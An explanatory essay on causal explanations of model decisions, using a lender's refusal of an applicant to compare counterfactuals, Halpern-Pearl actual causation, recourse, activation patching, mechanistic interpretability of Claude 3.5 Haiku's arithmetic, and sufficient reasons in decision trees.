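For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to the features after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

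d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. With this scaling, a £1,000 change in income counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding absolute changes, rather than their squares, also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features and so are easier to explain.

Their experiments show how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what changes to each student's data would have produced an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4, neither of which is possible. With the formula above, only the two students' exam scores changed.

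The second method also changed the race of the two black students in the sample to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depended on.

The search can also find changes too small to mean anything. Alterations barely visible to a person can make a classifier give a photograph a completely different label. The altered photographs fit the definition of a counterfactual and are very close to the originals. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the changed input is a possible case matters at least as much as how close it is to the real one.

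### Why no single feature caused Ana's refusal

Lawyers commonly test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. We can put that question to the lender's model about each of Ana's values, and then about pairs of them:

| Change to Ana's application | Output |
|---|---|
| Missed payments from 2 to 1 | Refuse |
| Debt from 12 to 10 | Refuse |
| Income from 25 to 30 | Refuse |
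| Debt to 10 and income to 30 | Refuse |
| Missed payments to 1 and debt to 10 | Approve |
| Missed payments to 1 and income to 30 | Approve |

No single change to Ana's form would have reversed the refusal, so by the lawyers' test nothing on the form caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Halpern's example is a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, either of which would have been enough.

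Halpern and Judea Pearl have worked on a definition of cause for such cases since 2001, and Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest. Let M be a causal model, u the circumstances that come from outside it (here, what is on the form), and φ the outcome. X may be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
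- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ fails if we set X to x′ and hold W at w: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, and the square brackets contain an intervention.

Ana's missed payments and debt together are a cause of her refusal. Both values are on her form, and the lender refused her, so AC1 holds. Setting missed payments to 1 and debt to 10 brings approval without holding anything else fixed, so AC2 holds. Neither value meets both conditions on its own, so AC3 holds. Missed payments and income together also meet all three conditions. Income and debt together fail AC2, and all three features together fail AC3 because two of them are enough to meet AC1 and AC2.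 The definition therefore gives two causes of Ana's refusal, each a pair of feature values.

In Halpern's terms, each feature is only part of a cause, though he notes that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. Missed payments belong to both pairs, so changing only the other entries on the form would not get Ana the loan.

We didn't need to hold any variables fixed to get this result, but AC2 lets us do so for cases where one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the lawyers' test doesn't count her throw as a cause. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause,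 because there is nothing we could hold fixed that would make the bottle's breaking depend on it.

The lender's decision tree works a little like this, since it refused Ana at the missed-payments test and never tested her debt. Suppose we add two variables to the causal model, "refused at the missed-payments test" (yes) and "refused at the debt test" (no). If we hold the second at "no" and change her missed payments to 1, she gets the loan. Her missed payments are now a cause on their own, and her income and debt are not even parts of one. A tree that tested debt first would make the same decision about every applicant, but by this method Ana's income and her debt would each be a cause of the refusal, and her missed payments would not.

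Halpern considers this sort of result a strength of the definition, since someone who puts the mechanism into the model presumably cares about it. A developer who wants to know which test fired does care. Ana has less reason to, because when she applies again the debt test will run as usual, and nobody will hold it at "no" for her. Because the answer depends on what is in the model, a lender asked for "the cause" also has some freedom to choose variables that produce the answer it prefers.

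### What the listener already knows

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines an explanation as a fact that the listener doesn't know for certain, but that would be an actual cause of the outcome if it were true, whatever else the listener is unsure about. A cause the listener already knows is therefore not an explanation for them. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. If we already know about his job, an account of how asbestos fibres cause cancer may explain his illness to us. Someone who knows what asbestos does but not where he worked needs to hear about his job.

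Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, set out a later version that uses the modified definition of cause. Let K be the set of situations that the listener considers possible. X = x explains φ relative to K if:

- in every situation in K where X = x and φ are both true, some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ;
- setting X to x would bring about φ in every situation in K;
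- no smaller part of X = x meets these two conditions;
- X = x and φ are true together in at least one situation in K.

This version has no clause that excludes facts the listener already knows, so we have to add that from Halpern and Pearl.

Suppose Ana's brother knows the lender's rule and her missed payments, but not what she earns or owes. For simplicity, we treat each of the rule's conditions as a yes-or-no variable. "Her income was below 30" does not explain the refusal to him, because for all he knows she has hardly any debt, in which case her income played no part. "Her income was below 30 and her debt was above 10" meets all the conditions for an explanation, and he did not already know it.

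Ana's accountant also knows the rule, and knows her income and debt but not her payment history. "She missed two payments" is sufficient for a refusal in every situation the accountant considers possible, and it is part of an actual cause wherever it is true. The accountant's explanation therefore differs from the brother's, although they asked about the same decision. Both could already have predicted the refusal, but each learns that fixing the problem they knew about would not have been enough.

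Ana presumably filled in the form, so she already knows all three numbers, but she doesn't know the rule, including its cut-offs. Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include part of the causal model for this kind of listener.

### Which pixels are enough?

These definitions suit image classifiers well, though they were not written for neural networks. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat each pixel as a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a masking value covers it. The output is 1 if the classifier gives the partly covered image the same label as the original. An explanation is a set of pixels that produces this label when all other pixels are covered, but no longer does so if any pixel in the set is covered too.

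Finding such a set exactly would require testing a number of combinations that doubles with every pixel, so their tool, ReX, approximates it. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles and covers them in every combination to see which ones the label depends on. It then divides those rectangles in the same way, and so on down to a few pixels. It repeats this from many starting divisions, ranks the pixels by their average score, and uncovers them from the highest-ranked down until the label comes back. The explanations took up 3% to 5% of the image on average.

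Images can be overdetermined too. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus", and so was the front tyre together with a sliver of the rear one. A tool that shows only one of these gives a true answer, but a reader who concludes that the classifier needs the rear tyre will be wrong.

It is harder to explain why a classifier found nothing. Tumours are rare, so nearly every brain scan gets the label "no tumour", and almost any pixel can seem to guarantee that label. Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities only over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near-certainty. The explanation must then include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. A radiologist would similarly go through the suspicious regions and explain why each is harmless.

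All this assumes that covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged. In 2024 Chockler and Halpern thought there might well be causal connections between pixels, but Chockler and colleagues now argue that there are none. The pixels in a picture of a bus are correlated because a bus is a solid object, but when someone stands in front of it, the bus pixels that remain visible do not change. That seems right for photographs, but it is much less plausible for the facts on a loan form.

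### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Missed payments cause the lender's model to refuse people, whether or not they cause anyone to default. Conversely, the most important real-world cause of a refusal may not be an input to the model. Suppose Ana lost her job last year, her income fell from 32 to 25, and she missed two payments while looking for work. If she had kept the job, her income would have stayed above 30, she would have missed no payments, and the lender would have approved the loan. The job loss made the difference, although no single item on the form did and the model received no information about the job loss.

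The distinction matters most for recourse. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that the model would have approved. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that it should not be read as advice, because changing one thing in the world changes others. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. A counterfactual explanation would give either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

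But suppose that people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A rise to $85,000 would then also bring the balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant would therefore need a rise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 given in the counterfactual.

Side effects can also make the advice useless. Suppose a farming team learns from a model that a higher field would improve its rice harvest, other things being equal. Moving uphill may also lower the air temperature by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the team may move and find that the predicted harvest has not improved. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making exactly the changes in a counterfactual reliably produces the counterfactual input only if the changed features have no effect on other features.

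They propose searching for the cheapest set of actions instead. For any proposed set, the method works out what the person's features would be afterwards. A feature that the person acts on takes its new value. Every other feature i becomes

xᵢ + fᵢ(its causes after the actions) − fᵢ(its causes before them)

where fᵢ is the equation that links the feature to its causes. In the savings example, the new balance is 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000, which gives the $28,000. The method keeps the cheapest set of actions after which the model would say yes.

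Karimi and colleagues tested their causal method on 50 people from a German dataset whom a model had classed as credit risks. Acting on ordinary counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than following the causal method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For example, an ordinary counterfactual would have had a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 wait until he was 38, while the causal method recommended applying a year later for $800 less. If the causal model is right, the method never requires more effort than ordinary counterfactuals. The size of the reduction is less certain, since Karimi and colleagues estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data and chose their own measure of effort.

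They also separate features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that can change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that cannot change at all. Ana cannot go back and make the payments she missed, but if the lender counts only recent ones, the number will fall over time. If it counts every payment she has ever missed, both of her smallest counterfactuals describe a change she can never make. Her other changes may have side effects. If she pays off 2,000 of debt with money set aside for another bill and then misses that bill, she could be back at two missed payments when she reapplies.

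Wachter and colleagues deliberately left such effects out of their method, partly because accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also wanted people to be able to use counterfactuals to check their own data for mistakes. Treating the features as independent is sensible for that purpose. If a clerk mistyped Ana's income, for example, correcting it does not change her debt. A counterfactual can therefore be sound evidence for contesting a decision even if it is poor advice about what to do next.

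### Many smallest changes

Ana's case has two minimal sets of changes, and which is smaller depends on the measure. Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's applicants is 10 for income, 4 for debt and 1 for missed payments.

| Measure of distance | Missed payments to 1, debt to 10 | Missed payments to 1, income to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the changes, in the form's units | 3 | 6 |
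| Sum of the changes, each divided by its deviation | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, if the deviation for income were 20 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The last row differs from the one above it only because other people's incomes vary more. Ana and the lender's rule are unchanged, but in the closest counterfactual she now earns more rather than owes less. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals instead of one, and their search can find several by starting from different points. Someone still has to choose which ones go in the letter. With three features Ana could read them all, but a model with hundreds of features may have far more than anyone would want to read.

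For larger models, even finding one smallest change can be impractical. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects what has been proved about this. A computer can quickly find the closest counterfactual for a single decision tree like the lender's. The problem is NP-hard for ensembles of trees and for ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit turns negative sums into zero and passes positive ones on. Nobody has an efficient method that always solves such a problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

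Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer even close to the best one for ReLU networks, ensembles of trees, or models that classify a case by its nearest neighbours. They scored answers with a version of Wachter and colleagues' formula, and their result holds even if the answer is allowed to be exponentially worse than the best one. Their proofs cover yes-or-no inputs and the worst case, so everyday searches may do much better. A lender can still check with a single run of the model that a particular change would have brought approval, but it often cannot promise that no smaller change would have done so.

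*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) presents an exact method for explaining small ReLU networks. Each pattern of on and off units covers one flat-sided region of possible inputs, and within that region the network reduces to a linear formula. To explain why the network chose an output, the method lists the inequalities that define the part of the input's region where the network makes that choice, and removes any redundant ones. To explain why the network did not choose another output, the method moves through neighbouring regions until it finds one where the network would choose that output.

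These descriptions are faithful to the network, but they can include boundaries where the network's decision is the same on both sides. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, and although many never occur, listing every region is generally infeasible even for small networks. The method explores only the regions near the input.

For continuous features such as income and debt, theorists have proved much less, and Artelt and colleagues found no results on how hard it is to compute counterfactuals that account for side effects.

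## Causal explanations of what happens inside the model

The lender's tree would make the same decisions if it tested debt before missed payments, so we can't learn which order it uses by changing the application form. To find out which steps a model took, researchers have to intervene on the values it computes between input and output, called activations in a neural network. They can read any activation exactly, overwrite it, and rerun the network as often as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that scientists in other fields rarely have such good access to what they study, but that researchers still typically don't know how their networks perform a given task.

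### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the lender replaces its decision tree with a small network that makes the same decisions. One neuron, which we can call the payments neuron, is 1 if the applicant has missed two or more payments and 0 otherwise. A debt neuron is 1 if income is below 30 and debt is above 10. The network refuses the loan if either neuron is 1. We can test the payments neuron in four steps:

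1. Run the network on Ana's application and save the activations. Both neurons are 1, and the network refuses.
2. Run it on the comparison applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 5 and no missed payments. Both neurons are 0, and the network approves.
3. Run the comparison application again, but overwrite the payments neuron with Ana's value and let the later layers respond as usual.
4. Compare the outputs. The network now refuses, so this neuron can cause a refusal.

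Patching in the other direction gives a less tidy result:

| Application | Activation copied in | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison applicant | Ana's payments neuron | Refuse |
| Comparison applicant | Ana's debt neuron | Refuse |
| Ana | The other applicant's payments neuron | Refuse |
| Ana | The other applicant's debt neuron | Refuse |
| Ana | Both of the other applicant's neurons | Approve |

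Either neuron is sufficient for a refusal, but neither is necessary for Ana's. Someone who tried only the first row might conclude that the payments neuron is the mechanism behind refusals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) find this mistake common enough to use as a case study in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, and they endorse patching in both directions as a partial remedy.

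Most neurons in real language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often intervene instead on patterns of activity that each seem to stand for one concept. These patterns are also called features, but we will call them internal features to distinguish them from input features, such as those on a loan form. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the internal features for Texas and switched on those for California, which they had found using a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model works out the state on the way to the capital, although they also found a shortcut operating alongside that route.

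### Matching an algorithm to a network

Patching can show that an activation affects the model's output without showing what the activation represents. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a simpler algorithm. The algorithm explains the network if corresponding interventions on both produce matching results.

The comparison needs a mapping, τ, that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, first require the mapping to be consistent. If h is the set of activations that feed into some step, we should get the same result whether we compute the step and then translate, or translate and then compute:

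τ(network step from h) = algorithm step from τ(h)

The condition on interventions uses pairs of inputs, b and s. We run the algorithm A on b, but set one of its variables, V, to the value it has on s. We also run the network N on b, but overwrite the neurons matched to V with their activations on s. The match is perfect if the outputs agree every time:

A(b; V ← V(s)) = τ(N(b; h_V ← h_V(s))) for every V, b and s

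Researchers score how well the outputs agree, with 1 as a perfect score. They usually estimate the score from a random sample of input pairs, because there are too many to test.

The choice of inputs can change the test's result. Suppose a researcher thinks the lender's debt neuron stands for "income below 30". The researcher copies the neuron's value from Ana's run into the run for an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and no missed payments. The algorithm, with its income variable set to "low", refuses this applicant, and so does the network. The researcher then does the same for the comparison applicant, whose debt is only 5. The algorithm approves, because a low income alone is no reason to refuse, but the network refuses. The neuron must therefore stand for low income and high debt together. The wrong label would have scored perfectly if the sample had included no applicants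 with low debt.

This method begins with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues note that nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Other researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then try to interpret it.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by the kind of explanation researchers are looking for, which has to meet four conditions: it must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

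A model-level explanation covers only the network. A language model's network takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The procedure that picks a word, the search tools and any other models are part of the surrounding system. Explanations that rely on reading a model's reasoning trace are therefore not model-level explanations.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause but isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist. This condition also excludes idealisations that help people predict a network's behaviour but don't correspond to anything in the network.

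A causal-mechanistic explanation gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. This definition excludes many explanations that Hempel would have accepted, such as "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated", which cites a law but no mechanism. It also excludes correlations and statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".

Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that an experiment could contradict, as the comparison applicant did for the "income below 30" label.

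Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider the excluded kinds of explanation worthless, and an explanation can meet the definition without being good. A complete trace of the network's arithmetic on one input seems to meet all four conditions, and they point out that it amounts to a proof that the network gives that output. But they think such a trace is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead includes the audience in its definition by requiring researchers to translate a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

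Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of faithfulness requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. For example, two methods of addition can both give 95, but the network may have used only one of them or neither.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues investigated the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original but uses 30 million internal features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which, removed the minor features and grouped the rest by hand. They treated the graph as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by intervening in that model.

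To label the features involved in addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes running in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which in turn activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

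The routes then combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither route carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

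The best evidence for the table-entry feature comes from text with no explicit sum. The feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature does what its label implies. Because the label also fits the result of an intervention in this unfamiliar setting, it is unlikely to be merely a plausible explanation of how the model adds 36 and 59.

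The graph as a whole is less certain. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the researchers fill the gaps with error terms they cannot interpret. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples come from the successes. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The method also treated the model's attention, the process that moves information between words, as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention to the graphs.

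### Addition in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of addition in a leading model from 2026. Much of the 2026 research on arithmetic is on smaller or older models, and its results are mixed.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons represent numbers as positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at position 6, and adding 59 moves it to position 5. This resembles Haiku's last-digit route, so the two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also found a compact core of neurons that models use for sums in symbols, code and word problems.

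Other results suggest that models use less general methods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* treats the 28 neurons as a general algorithm, whereas *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) cites findings that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics". In its own tests on a version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic, the last digits of the two numbers being added were easy to read from the activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent.

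Carrying may also be more common than Haiku's example suggests. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies sums of several numbers and finds that the activations for each digit of the answer fall into separate groups according to the amount carried. This is weaker evidence than patching, because the network may not use a value that can be read from its activations.

Researchers could repeat the whole analysis on each new model or check whether an old explanation still applies. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without having to interpret either one, and demonstrates it on toy models and pre-trained language models.

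### Is there one true account?

More than one explanation of the same model can pass every test. Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same outputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

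The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. In one with two hidden layers of three neurons, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. They also started from the algorithm, testing only two, and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, with some for each. In total, over 45,000 explanations met the field's own standards, and most were incompatible with one another.

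The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks. That gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears at their scale. Researchers have also produced conflicting explanations without looking for them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that analysed the same model and proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms, both of which appeared valid.

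Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless think that a network has a unique true explanation. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories:

1. Networks predict new cases so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structure did not correspond to structure in the world.
2. So there is a real structure inside the network for an explanation to match.
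3. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it would be another miracle if it were far from that structure.
4. So an explanation that does this is probably close to the truth.

The XOR networks cast doubt on the third step, since thousands of incompatible explanations passed strict tests and they cannot all be close to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the tests were not strict enough. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit by itself without requiring it to account for the neurons it left out, and they suggest adding that requirement. But researchers who study large models rarely meet that standard either, so the argument gives little support to most existing explanations.

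Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists explain the same animal through its organs, its cells and its molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. This is a good reason not to worry when two explanations differ only in their level of detail. But it doesn't resolve the XOR cases, where Méloux and colleagues held both the behaviour and the style of explanation fixed and the explanations still conflicted.

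Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly what their evidence establishes. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, illustrated here with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Question | Example | What an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusals? | We can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing them alter how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusals on the prompts tested |
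| Counterfactual | Would a change have made the model refuse this particular request? | The change would have worked in this case |

None of these answers shows that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the mechanism will work on new kinds of request. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely.

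They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further assumptions. That seems too pessimistic for a network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to decide what "without this component" means, a problem they also raise. Researchers can set a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, and the choice may affect the result, as may the choice of how to remove a word from a prompt.

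### Prediction and control without uniqueness

A pragmatist can accept all this but deny that it matters. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might likewise need only to support prediction and control. Some interpretability researchers now judge their methods by how well they perform on measurable practical tasks, whether or not those methods find the true mechanism.

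Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if the test rules out explanations that would fail in use. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question and interventions that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on what someone plans to do. Rival explanations are harmless as long as they agree about the interventions that person will make. Suppose the lender's network has two identical payments neurons, either of which is enough for a refusal. One explanation attributes refusals to the left neuron and another to the right. Both predict every decision correctly, so a developer who only wants to forecast refusals can use either. But if a developer tries to remove the payments test by deleting the left neuron, the network will still refuse the same people.

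### How much detail helps, and whom

The right amount of detail also depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any interpretation of a network is made at a chosen level of precision. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much finer one. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues write that finding the group of activations that carry a concept may be enough to steer a model towards it, even if their individual roles are unclear. But to edit one piece of knowledge, a developer needs to separate the individual elements.

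An internal explanation adds little for Ana. "The payments neuron was active" means nothing to her until someone translates it as "you had missed two or more payments", and the lender could have found that out more easily by changing the numbers on her form.

A doctor might gain more if the explanation is in medical terms. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and it suggested asking about visual disturbances. Internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor who knows which diagnosis led to a suggestion can check whether that diagnosis fits the patient. The researchers warn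 that this was a simple textbook case and that it doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

Developers can use details that neither of them can. A developer who knows that a model adds with a general circuit has some reason to expect correct answers to new sums, as long as the model keeps using that circuit. If the model relies on shortcuts instead, the developer knows to test sums unlike those in training. But people mostly use systems that combine a model with search, other software or further models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explaining the network alone may not explain what such a system does.

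More detail will not help anyone if a model relies on concepts that people cannot understand at all, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts". They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if few such concepts are important to a model's behaviour, and they leave it to others to find out whether this condition holds.

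## Complete records of a decision: paths, formulas and logs

Raw records include decision paths, filled-in formulas, logs, and the list of every weight and activation in a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a full trace of a network's arithmetic may be a poor explanation, but someone who distrusts the lender may still prefer such a record to the lender's summary of it. A language model's reasoning trace looks like a log of its steps, but it may not record them faithfully.

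The main argument for raw records is that nobody can hide anything by choosing what to show. If the lender hands over everything, it can't mislead Ana by mentioning only her missed payments.

However, someone still has to decide what goes into the record. Ana's path shows that her income was below 30, but not where the lender got the figure of 25. If a clerk mistyped that figure, the path is still a complete account of what the model did, but it doesn't show the mistake.

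### What Ana's path includes and omits

Ana's path is "income below 30, two or more missed payments, refused". Every entry is true, but the path is a misleading explanation of why the lender refused her.

The path includes Ana's income, but the refusal didn't depend on it, so a higher income alone would change nothing. Ana could easily read the path as a combination of two problems and expect a higher income to solve one of them.

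The path also omits her debt. If she reapplied with the same income and only one missed payment, her debt would get her refused again. She would get the loan if she fixed both problems in the path, but raising her income by 5,000 may be much harder than paying off 2,000 of debt, and the path doesn't show that paying off the debt would work just as well.

Both faults come from the order of the tests. If the tree tested missed payments first, Ana's path would be "two or more missed payments, refused". That path drops the unnecessary entry but gives her no information about income or debt. So although nobody edited the path, the tree's design determined its contents.

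### Sufficient reasons

We can say exactly which entries a decision needed. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's values that guarantees the output whatever the other values are, and that stops guaranteeing it if we remove any member of the set. Researchers also call this an abductive explanation or a PI-explanation, short for "prime implicant". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, define it as follows. Let κ be the model, v the applicant's values and c the output. A set of features X is sufficient if

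for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

and it is a sufficient reason if no smaller part of X also meets this condition.

The decision about Ana has two sufficient reasons. One is her two missed payments, and the other is her income of 25 together with her debt of 12. These correspond to the two places where Strevens's filter could stop.

Her path matches neither of them. It has one entry too many for the first and lacks half of the second.

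The model will refuse her as long as any one of these sufficient reasons is intact, so a change that gets her the loan has to alter at least one value in each. The smallest such changes are to missed payments and debt, or to missed payments and income. Each sufficient reason, in turn, includes at least one value from every smallest change. Both relationships hold for other models too, so a computer that has found all the smallest changes can work out all the sufficient reasons from them.

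To shorten a path to a sufficient reason, Izza and colleagues go through its features one at a time. For Ana, the procedure is:

1. Let income take any value. Every path to approval requires fewer than two missed payments, so none of them is open to her. Income can go.
2. Let missed payments take any value as well. An applicant with an income of 30 or more and no missed payments would get the loan, so approval is now possible. Missed payments must stay.
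3. The remaining entry, "two or more missed payments", is a sufficient reason.

This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is much harder (NP-hard), and a single decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons.

The procedure can remove income from Ana's path, but it can't add debt. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), distinguishes reasons that use only the entries on the path from reasons that can use anything on the form. The 2022 paper uses only the first kind, because a reason from outside the path does little to explain why the tree gives the same output to everyone who follows that path. This suits someone studying the tree, but Ana also needs to know about her debt, because it is enough to get her refused again.

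### How often paths contain unnecessary entries

Four of the five paths in the lender's tree contain an entry that the decision didn't need:

| Path | Output | Entries that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 30, two or more missed payments | Refuse | Two or more missed payments |
| Income below 30, fewer than two missed payments, debt above 10 | Refuse | Income below 30, debt above 10 |
| Income below 30, fewer than two missed payments, debt 10 or less | Approve | Fewer than two missed payments, debt 10 or less |
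| Income 30 or more, two or more missed payments | Refuse | Two or more missed payments |
| Income 30 or more, fewer than two missed payments | Approve | Both entries |

A tree that tested missed payments first, then income, then debt would have only four paths, two of them redundant. But every tree for the lender's rule has at least one redundant path. In a tree without any, applicants whose only problem was missed payments would follow a path that tested only missed payments, and applicants whose only problem was debt on a low income would follow a path that tested only income and debt. Ana has both problems, so she would fit both paths, but a tree sends each applicant down only one. Izza and colleagues prove that only a very restricted class of rules has a tree without redundancy.

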